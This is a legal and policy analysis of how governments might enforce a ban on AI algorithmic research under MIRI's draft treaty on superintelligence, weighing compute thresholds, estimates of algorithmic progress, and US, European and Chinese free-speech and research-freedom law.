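# Enforcement instruments for restricting AI research and their civil-liberties costs

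## What would a ban on AI research forbid, and why would a pause need one?

Proposals to pause or halt advanced AI usually focus on computing hardware, because developers build the most capable systems on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Some proposals would also restrict research, meaning the work that people do with equations, code and small experiments and then share with one another. A government could enforce such a restriction in four main ways: licensing researchers, monitoring their communications, classifying their results, or reviewing their papers before publication. States already use versions of each in other fields, and each limits freedoms that scientists in democracies mostly take for granted.

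The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty of this kind in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI development well short of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence, for legal purposes, as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft's promoters call it preliminary and admit in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) that they are not policy experts. It is still useful here because its clauses on research spell out what they would forbid.

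### Training runs and compute thresholds

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and a training run is the computation that adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. Scher and colleagues use the term broadly to include both pre-training, when a model first learns from an enormous body of data, and post-training, when developers refine the result. Engineers measure a run's size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it requires. The Nvidia H100, which the draft uses as its reference chip, performs 990 trillion of these per second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) would take one such chip 32 years, or a thousand chips twelve days.

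A compute threshold is a legal limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train a model. The MIRI draft has two main thresholds, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It prohibits training above the higher one. Between the two, a developer must report the run beforehand, give inspectors supervised access to the code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone may train a model below 10²² FLOP without reporting it. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement, many of which anyone can already download.

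Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but they limit training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas FLOP are fairly easy to count. They set the threshold for the prohibition slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

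A second rule would require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be moved into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so using them to break the prohibition at 10²⁴ would take about two years. This all assumes that training with 10²⁴ operations will continue to produce models about as capable as it does today.

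### How research erodes a threshold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists computation, data, and algorithms as three inputs to progress in AI. Algorithms are the methods that turn computation and data into a working system. Algorithmic research is work on methods that reach a given capability with less computation, or a higher capability with the same computation. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3, an OpenAI model several years older, but does far better on a standard test of general knowledge.

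Suppose that the computation needed for some fixed capability falls by a factor *r* every year. A capability that costs 10²⁴ FLOP today then costs 10²⁴ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. The draft's two thresholds lie a factor of 100 apart, so the time it takes for a prohibited capability to slide all the way down to the unmonitored zone is

*t* = log 100 / log *r*.

If *r* is 3, that comes to about 4.2 years, and if *r* is 6, about 2.6 years. After that, 16 unregistered chips can produce in a week what the treaty was meant to prevent, and the run requires no report or permission.

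The draft lets officials keep lowering the thresholds, but lower thresholds mean monitoring smaller machines. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, then after ten years the original capability would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in 18 minutes. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer could finish the same run in at most two days, ignoring memory and other practical limits. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, think it would be wrong to try, and consider restricting research the less bad option.

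They give two further reasons. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and a future jump might come with little warning. Second, there may be entirely different routes to capable AI that need far less computation than current methods, and a limit on FLOP would miss them.

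Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reaches a similar conclusion for governments that only want to keep the option of a halt. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would likely require some limits on research, and rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The point about reversal seems right, since nobody can withdraw a method once thousands of people know it. But "a few months" looks too short if progress is slow. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a one-year pause only needs to set its compute threshold three times lower, which is a tolerable safety margin. If it falls tenfold, the threshold has to be ten times lower. How badly a pause needs a research ban therefore depends on how long the pause lasts and on the size of *r*, which is surprisingly hard to estimate.

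### How fast does the needed computation fall?

The most commonly used figure is threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that covered 2012 to 2023. Several later estimates are close. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold, by taking the fall in the price of using AI models and dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats all three figures as being in near agreement.

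Other recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Ho and colleagues, estimates sixfold progress a year by its main method, and tenfold or twentyfold by two alternatives. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level with the least computation, and finds that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Catch-up progress means reaching a level that someone else has already reached. It is especially relevant to a treaty threshold, because the dangerous capability the threshold guards against stays fixed while the computation needed to reach it falls. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post objected that the method tracks the fall in computation needed to reach benchmark scores, and so overstates catch-up progress in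 general.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the whole set for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he warns that this guess might change from day to day. He notes that developers seldom disclose how much computation they used, so the datasets are tiny and can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the computation, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold improvement per year. Ho's own 2024 model also assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment. This assumption is false, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, showed that it could bias the result substantially in either direction.

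At the low end, Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. The table converts these rates into the time it takes for the compute needed for a capability to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and size fixed | 1.6× | 9.8 |
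| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess (80% interval) | 10× (2× to 50×) | 2.0 (6.6 to 1.2) |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16× to 60× | 1.7 to 1.1 |

Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites growth of about 1.3 times a year in the FLOP a dollar buys. Cheaper hardware does not move a model across a FLOP threshold, but together with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, it makes a given capability a hundred times cheaper in about 3.4 years.

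What a research ban would achieve depends on where algorithmic gains come from, and recent papers complicate the case for a ban as MIRI first made it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach's team compared older and newer designs. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, it would exceed 20,000-fold. On this reading, a few good ideas account for most of the measured progress, and they produced large gains because developers kept scaling up. A cap on computation would then slow algorithmic progress even without a research ban. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago group for Epoch AI, supports this view, reporting that the largest advances have historically needed a lot of computation to develop and check. The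 extrapolation is the weak point in the argument, because Gundlach's experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short.

Ho also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data. If so, a ban that covered only algorithms in the narrow sense would miss a large share of it. The MIRI draft avoids this gap by including data curation and data generation in its definition of frontier methods. That definition also covers people who are not theorists, including the staff of data suppliers such as Surge AI, which had revenue of more than $1 billion.

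A compute threshold would still fail in a very long halt. Even at 1.6-fold a year, the gap between the draft's two thresholds closes in under ten years, and Scher and colleagues have a longer halt in mind.

### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the draft creates a category called Restricted Research. It covers four kinds of work:

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation required;
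- methods for spreading training across many sites, where these would allow development outside monitored facilities, and methods built to evade the thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last two items protect the monitoring of chips. Inspectors can track chips largely because advanced ones are so complex to make and are made in so few places. Research into new manufacturing methods could end that. More efficient chips let a data centre use less electricity for the same performance, so it is easier to hide.

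An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort all Restricted Research into two tiers. Controlled Research could continue, but the state where it happens would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Banned Research could not continue. States also could not assist, encourage or share Banned Research, which under the draft includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, supplying chips or tools for it, and bringing collaborators together. A professor who explains a banned training method in a graduate seminar would fall under the same clause as the company that runs it. Scher and colleagues wrote the list this broadly to stop a firm from splitting a project across borders so that no single country sees a violation, for instance by hiring someone in one country to operate chips in another.

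The draft permits and encourages AI research for specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots with specific tasks, so long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. That boundary is difficult to draw because the same method can serve both purposes. For example, the draft lists optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, among its frontier methods. Someone who invents a better optimiser while building a model to read X-rays has done medical research and may also have made every large language model cheaper to train. Article VIII would cover her work only if the saving were "dramatic" or the gain "significant", and it quantifies neither term. The accompanying commentary is broader. In it, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover *all* research that might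 make AI more efficient to train. They hope for negligible damage outside AI and accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

The approved list of techniques also restricts research. A monitored run may use only methods on that list, so a researcher could legally think of a new method outside the restricted categories and still be unable to try it at scale.

The Research Controls division interprets the categories, answers researchers' questions and may propose changes, including to the definition of Restricted Research. Each member state has a representative there, but real control lies with the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, and the Executive Council. The Director-General can redraw the boundaries immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council initially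 has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Researchers can ask for clarification but have no court under Article VIII in which to contest the answer, and no legislature votes on changes to the definition.

Scher and colleagues suggest starting domestic enforcement with publication and funding, because they think most researchers "want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". This reasoning is plausible for university scientists and company staff, but it applies less to a state programme, where the government would be breaking the ban it is supposed to enforce.

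### How long, and what exists already

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until superintelligence can be made safe, "potentially decades". They think five years might reduce the risk a good deal but might not be enough. One of the conditions they suggest for lifting the halt is that alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a years-long record of solving its problems. Some proposals would also use the time to let cognitively enhanced researchers grow up and work on those problems, which would take around twenty years. Over twenty years, a threefold annual gain compounds to a factor of about 3.5 billion. The trend is unlikely to hold that long, but even a small fraction of that gain would make a threshold ineffective.

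By early October 2026, governments and laboratories had agreed to nothing close to such a ban. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release, but developers take part voluntarily (Newsday, 2026). The framework behind the order was not public in September, when a coalition asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The federal government has also used stronger measures against particular models. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of a third. Those measures governed access to finished systems and did not restrict research.

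On 28 July a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared with more than 1,200 signatures from staff at frontier AI companies. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows the field, later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they call for neither a stop nor a pause. They turn to governments because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarises it, competition keeps any one laboratory from slowing down alone. In early September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws published a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urging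 the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary arrangement for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. As described, the accord does not limit what anyone may research.

Barnett discusses restrictions on algorithmic research as something governments might adopt one day, and names no state that already has them. Older laws do restrict some individual results. Scher and colleagues list three American ones that a government could build on: export rules that count sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, arms regulations that hampered private work on cryptography until 1996, and secrecy orders on patent applications. These apply to particular technologies or inventions, and would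 not normally cover a general paper on how to train models more cheaply.

### Four instruments and three yardsticks

The draft would have each state create or empower an agency to deter Restricted Research, but it leaves most details of domestic enforcement open. A government could intervene at four points in the life of an idea.

A researcher licence is official permission that a named person must hold before doing a defined kind of research, so the state decides who may look for new methods at all. During the work, officials can monitor communications, recording whom researchers contact, or what they say and write, to detect forbidden projects. Classification applies once a result exists and makes it an offence to disclose the result to anyone without clearance. Prepublication review comes last and requires researchers to submit a finished manuscript, talk or code to a reviewer, who can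 hold it back.

A licence is required before research starts, so it burdens everyone who wants to enter the field, including the large majority who would never have found anything dangerous. Review comes later and burdens only people with something to publish, but by then the author, her co-authors and probably many of their colleagues know the result.

This report compares the instruments by how intrusive they are, which depends on how many people a measure reaches, how private the information it exposes is, and how long it lasts. The number of people affected depends heavily on who counts as an AI researcher. Scher and colleagues put the researchers at top AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the leading AI conferences at about 70,000.

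An instrument's effectiveness is how long it delays the discovery, spread or use of a method that would undermine the thresholds. A rule that works well on a large company may do little to delay three people with ordinary computers.

Openness to abuse concerns the other ways an official could use a power. An official who can refuse a licence to a dangerous project can use the same procedure to refuse one to a critic of the government. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

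## What rights protect research, and when may a state override them?

Ordinary algorithmic research goes through three stages, which the law treats differently. Suppose a researcher tests an idea for a better optimiser on small models, then publishes a paper explaining it, and a company later runs her code on a large cluster. A state could restrict any of these stages, and the MIRI draft would restrict all three, since its thresholds limit what people may run and Article VIII covers both forbidden experiments and papers about them.

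In the United States, scientific papers are the best-protected part of research because they are speech, and the First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Experiments have less protection. The Supreme Court has praised academic freedom but has never recognised a right to experiment, and governments have long regulated laboratory work with animals, patients and radioactive material. Running code is usually even less like speech. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* points out that writing software for a driverless car can be expressive, but running it steers a car. Some computation is expressive, such as the program behind Refik Anadol's artwork *Unsupervised*. But a compute threshold applies equally to artists and arms makers, so a court would probably treat it as a rule about machines rather than speech. A ban on algorithmic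 research is harder to defend because it has to cover papers too.

### Prior restraint

American judges are especially hostile to prior restraint, which blocks speech before it occurs, because the public never sees what the censor held back. The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near ran a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters, in crudely antisemitic articles. A judge closed it under a state law that treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. It left a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

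In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, six to three. Its joint opinion in *New York Times v. United States* held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. The famous standard, that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", comes from a separate opinion by Justice Stewart, which Justice White joined.

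*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might receive AI restrictions, mistakenly attributes that standard to the joint opinion. The error makes little difference to the standard's influence, because the majority needed Stewart's and White's votes. In separate opinions, White and Justice Marshall both stressed that Congress had not authorised such injunctions. A statute that expressly authorised them for AI research would put the government in a stronger position than Nixon's lawyers had.

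The government would still have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A paper on cheaper training does no harm until someone adopts the method, gathers the chips, trains a model, and loses control of it or misuses it. Each step takes time and might not happen. If the feared outcome is human extinction, the government could easily argue that the damage is irreparable, but not that it is direct or immediate. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous AI, concede that only hard evidence would satisfy the test. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential in the way that the nuclear bomb's makers had demonstrated its power. A federal judge did block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), but the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled.

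### Punishing publication afterwards

A legislature might try to avoid these problems by prosecuting researchers after they publish. That is not technically a prior restraint, but the penalty would depend on what the paper contained, and American courts distrust such laws too. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, distinguishes restrictions based on viewpoint, restrictions based on subject regardless of viewpoint, and restrictions that don't depend on content. A ban on papers about efficient training is based on subject, since an official has to read a paper to know whether the ban covers it.

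A law that restricts speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces intermediate scrutiny. The government's interest then need only be important, and the rule may restrict somewhat more speech than strictly necessary if it leaves people other ways to communicate.

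Preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest if the court accepts that the risk is real. The state would have more trouble showing that a research ban is narrowly tailored. A ban on all efficiency research would cover thousands of papers that matter only to people with small models, and it would miss the same ideas in papers posted from countries outside the agreement. The Supreme Court accepts imperfect tailoring. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), it upheld a rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, although the rule left them other ways to raise it. But a research ban would close off much of a scientific field, far more than the one kind of request restricted in that case.

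Mark and Scher's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, both listed by the government as terrorist organisations, how to use international law and settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute made it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training. The Supreme Court treated the teaching as speech but upheld the ban, six to three. It reasoned that support of any kind frees a group's other resources for violence and can lend it legitimacy, and it deferred to Congress and the executive on the danger. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts might also accept speculative, future harms from AI as grounds for restrictions. They apply this to the release of model weights, which would save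 a dangerous group the cost of training its own model.

This seems fair for a researcher who tutors a banned laboratory, but much less so for one who posts a paper for everybody. The Court stressed that the statute covered only speech directed to the listed groups or coordinated with them, and that Americans remained free to say what they liked about those groups independently. Open publication is among the clearest examples of independent speech.

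### Licences and the *Freedman* safeguards

States may sometimes require permission before speech, if the procedure is good enough. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The board admitted that it would have approved the film, but Maryland convicted him for skipping the step. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court threw out the conviction and set three conditions for such schemes:

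- the censor must go to court to stop the film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it;
- any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must do no more than preserve the status quo;
- the court must decide promptly.

Mark and Scher add that the official must follow clear standards, a requirement from a 1969 case about a civil-rights march in Birmingham, Alabama. Later decisions relaxed the *Freedman* conditions for some business licences, and in a 2002 case about gatherings in Chicago's parks, the Court dropped them for content-neutral permits.

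Article VIII would fail these conditions if Congress simply copied it into law, because it doesn't quantify "dramatic" savings, gives researchers no court to appeal to, and sets no deadline for a decision. Congress could fix all three problems, but a workable deadline would be the hardest to set. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to start proceedings over imported obscene pictures and 60 days to finish them. A judge can examine a picture quickly, but finding out whether an optimiser still helps at 10²⁴ FLOP may take a large training run, which the treaty itself forbids.

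People can also sign away some of this protection. The Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement that Frank Snepp had signed as a CIA officer. But in *Stanford v. Sullivan*, a federal court refused to let a health agency impose a similar condition on a university's research contract.

### Is code speech?

Researchers share algorithmic work as code as much as prose, and three American cases from the 1990s and early 2000s deal with code. Two are about encryption, which the government was trying at the time to keep from foreigners, much as MIRI would keep training methods from everyone.

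As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption system called Snuffle. Federal rules listed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a State Department licence, and posting it online could count as exporting. In 1992 he asked the department whether he could publish Snuffle's source code (the version of a program that people write and read) and a paper describing the system. It said he needed a licence. He sued, complaining that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm". The department then conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence, but still required one for the code.

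The district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code was speech, like mathematical or musical notation, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. According to an essay on the legal site Lawfare, she also argued that object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, was a protected language. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her result by two votes to one, on narrower grounds and only for source code. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licence requirement burdened their speech, and that it lacked the *Freedman* safeguards.

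No court has to follow *Bernstein* today. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the first opinion, as it does when it grants such a rehearing. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the export rules and the court sent the case back to the district court. That left only Judge Patel's rulings, and one district judge's rulings do not bind another. Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case, but in fact the court withdrew its opinion.

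Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he needed a licence to post them but could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code. A district judge sided with the government, reasoning that source code is mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit reversed, calling source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". It said courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. The court then returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. *Junger* still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

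The third case went against the publisher. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and others produced DeCSS, a program that broke the encryption used to prevent copying of DVDs. Eric Corley posted it on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*, and eight film studios sued him under a 1998 law against distributing tools that defeat copy protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed with him that code, including object code, can be speech, but it upheld the injunction against him. The court reasoned that a recipe does nothing until a person reads it and decides to cook, whereas a program can act almost at once with very little human thought. Because the law targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

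Later cases mostly follow *Corley*'s pattern. Mark and Scher list decisions that upheld an indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software and restrictions on computer files used to make untraceable guns. The judges disagreed on whether software is speech, but agreed that the government could regulate what software does.

A government enforcing a treaty could therefore ban working code more easily than a written description of what the code does. Under *Corley*, it could argue that a working implementation of a new optimiser is a tool. It could not make that argument about four pages of equations and English describing the same optimiser, even though a competent engineer could turn those pages into code in an afternoon.

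### Algorithms and weights

Mark and Scher instead distinguish the algorithms that train and run a model from the weights that training produces. They expect courts to protect algorithms because people write, read and refine them, often in Python, and teach them in graduate courses. Weights are trillions of numbers that nobody discusses one by one. Because weights instruct a machine, Mark and Scher liken them to object code and expect courts to leave them unprotected. They compare this to a skyscraper, whose architectural plans may be expressive, though nobody has a free-speech right to ignore the structural plans. MIRI cautions in its online introduction to the work, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), that the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise and that the analysis is a starting point.

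The half about algorithms looks sound, except for Mark and Scher's suggestion that research in a commercial setting might get less protection. American law gives less protection to commercial speech, but that mostly means advertising and other offers to sell something. A technical paper is not an advertisement just because its author works for Google. Newspapers are also published for profit, and they do not lose protection for it.

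The claim about weights is more open to challenge. Legibility is a poor test, because a compressed music file is also an unreadable string of numbers, and no court would let the government ban one for its lyrics. The output a machine produces from the numbers is what matters. Comparing weights to object code does not settle whether they are protected, because *Corley* extended the First Amendment to object code. Researchers also publish weights, much as they share data, so that others can check their results or study what goes on inside a model.

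A better version of the argument uses Owen Healy's concept of "functional speech," speech that transmits its message straight to an object with no human in between. Almost everyone who downloads model weights wants to run them rather than learn what somebody thought. A rule about releasing weights could therefore survive intermediate scrutiny even if weights were speech, so a court might never need to decide whether they are.

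The contrary view is based on readers' rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that Americans had a right to receive foreign communist propaganda, and struck down a law that required them to ask the post office in writing to deliver it. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by TechFreedom, an advocacy group that opposes much technology regulation, applies this right to what AI systems write. If people have a right to read a model's output, a ban on the weights that produce it starts to resemble a ban on printing presses. Another essay on Lawfare argues that rules aimed at language models call for strict scrutiny. Peter Salib, a law professor, replies that the outputs are not the protected speech of the programmer, the user or the machine. In 2025 a Florida district court rejected a free-speech argument for dismissing a suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's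 suicide. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

The dispute over weights hardly matters for a research ban. If Mark and Scher are right, a government has fairly broad power over the release of models but much less over papers on how to train them. Article VIII depends mostly on the power to restrict papers.

### Research freedom in Europe and international law

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", which covers research itself and not just speech about it. The EU's Court of Justice relied on Article 13 in 2020 to rule against a Hungarian law that had driven the Central European University out of Budapest. Article 52 permits limits on Charter rights if they are set by statute, respect the essence of the right, and are proportionate. The Charter binds member states only when they implement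 EU law, and national security remains mainly their own responsibility.

The text of Germany's Basic Law gives research stronger protection. Under Article 5(3), "research and teaching shall be free", with no list of permitted limits. German courts allow statutes to restrict this freedom only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as human life. The Federal Constitutional Court can accept restrictions even when the risk is uncertain. In 2010 it upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of field-trial sites, although scientists had not settled how dangerous the crops were. Article 5(1) also forbids censorship outright, which the court interprets as a ban on requiring authors to submit work for approval before publication. Mandatory prepublication review might therefore be harder to defend in German courts than a criminal ban on publishing.

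Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states including the United Kingdom, protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas". States may limit this freedom by law where that is "necessary in a democratic society" for listed aims, including national security and public safety. The European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 10 to scientists. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), it ruled against a Swiss order that forbade a researcher to claim that microwaved food was dangerous, although his was a minority view. The court allows some prior restraint but examines it with particular care. In 1991 it accepted British injunctions against newspaper reports of *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir, until the book was published in the United States, but not after. A German ban on publishing a research method would be hard to justify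 for the same reason if the method were already available on a Brazilian website.

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress, so both researchers and patients waiting for a better diagnostic model have an interest at stake. Article 4 allows limits set by law to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The committee that monitors the Covenant can criticise states but cannot strike down a law. China has ratified the Covenant, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has not.

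### The proportionality test, worked through

Under the proportionality test, a limit on a right must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for a legitimate aim. Suppose a German statute with no end date made it a crime to publish any method that cuts the computation needed to train a general-purpose model by two-thirds. A doctoral student in Munich who has found such a method challenges the law.

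Judges would first ask whether the law is clear enough for a researcher to know what it forbids. A threshold such as "to a third" is clearer than "dramatically", though she may not know how her method behaves at scales she has never tried. The law's aim, protecting human life, is legitimate and has constitutional rank.

A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve the aim. With threefold yearly progress, her method alone would cut the time a prohibited capability takes to reach the draft's unmonitored zone from 4.2 years to 3.2. Keeping the method secret would therefore delay this by up to a year, if nobody else finds it. That is probably enough to make secrecy a suitable measure, because German courts give legislators leeway in their predictions when assessing suitability.

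A measure is necessary if no milder one would work as well. Instead of banning a paper, the state could let the researcher publish it and divide every threshold by three. The largest unregistered cluster would then shrink from 16 H100s to about five, which would burden some firms but not restrict science. For one paper, the ban may well fail the necessity test because this alternative exists. After four such papers, though, the limit would be a fifth of an H100, and inspectors would be checking home computers. A government would have to argue that the bans are necessary because of the papers' combined effect, even though banning any single paper rarely is. A court might accept that argument, as courts do for pollution, where each car contributes little.

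The last step weighs the burden on the student against the benefit to everyone else. Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, proposed a formula for this. With the two rights given equal importance in the abstract, it reduces to

*W* = (*I*ₗ × *R*ₗ) / (*I*ᵣ × *R*ᵣ),

where *I* is how serious the interference would be, on a scale of 1 (light), 2 (moderate) and 4 (serious), and *R* is how reliable the evidence for it is: 1 if certain, ½ if plausible, ¼ if merely not evidently false. The subscript l refers to life, which suffers if the state does nothing, and r to research, which suffers if it acts. The restriction wins if *W* is above 1 and loses if it is below. At exactly 1 the legislature may choose. The danger to life is serious (4), and the burden on research is certain (1).

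| Restriction on the student | Evidence of danger not evidently false | Plausible | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite ban on publishing (serious, 4) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Delay of a year or two (moderate, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Delay of a few weeks (light, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The indefinite ban loses unless the danger is certain, in which case it ties. The table scores the delays too favorably, because a few weeks of secrecy also protect life less than a ban would. Judges do not calculate this way, and someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could object that a theorist might grade the loss of one life as "serious", so a scale that stops there, at 4, leaves out the whole case for the treaty. The objection is reasonable, but if the scale had no ceiling, any government that could describe a large enough disaster would win every case, however thin its evidence. Defenders of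 a ban would do better to strengthen the evidence for the danger, which would raise *R*.

### One treaty, three legal systems

The same Article VIII would therefore meet different obstacles in the United States and Europe. In the United States, the outcome would depend largely on the kind of restriction. A court would probably uphold compute thresholds and probably strike down a ban on papers. A restriction that violates the Constitution would be invalid even if a treaty required it, since a plurality of the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no treaty can override the Constitution. European courts would protect experiments more than American courts do and papers somewhat less, and they would closely examine a ban's duration, exceptions and supporting evidence. They would not defer entirely to the treaty either. In its 2008 *Kadi* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck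 down a European measure implementing United Nations sanctions because it violated basic rights.

China's constitution also promises freedom of speech, in Article 35, and freedom of scientific research, in Article 47. Article 51 subordinates both to the interests of the state and society, and no Chinese court can strike down a statute for violating either freedom. Only the National People's Congress, which passes the laws, and its Standing Committee can review whether they comply with the constitution. Sunstein cites draft Chinese rules from 2023 that would have required companies' generative AI to reflect "socialist core values", and considers such rules unimaginable in the United States, Canada or Europe. A Chinese research ban could take effect within weeks, and a scientist who thought it too broad could petition officials but could not get a judge to suspend it.

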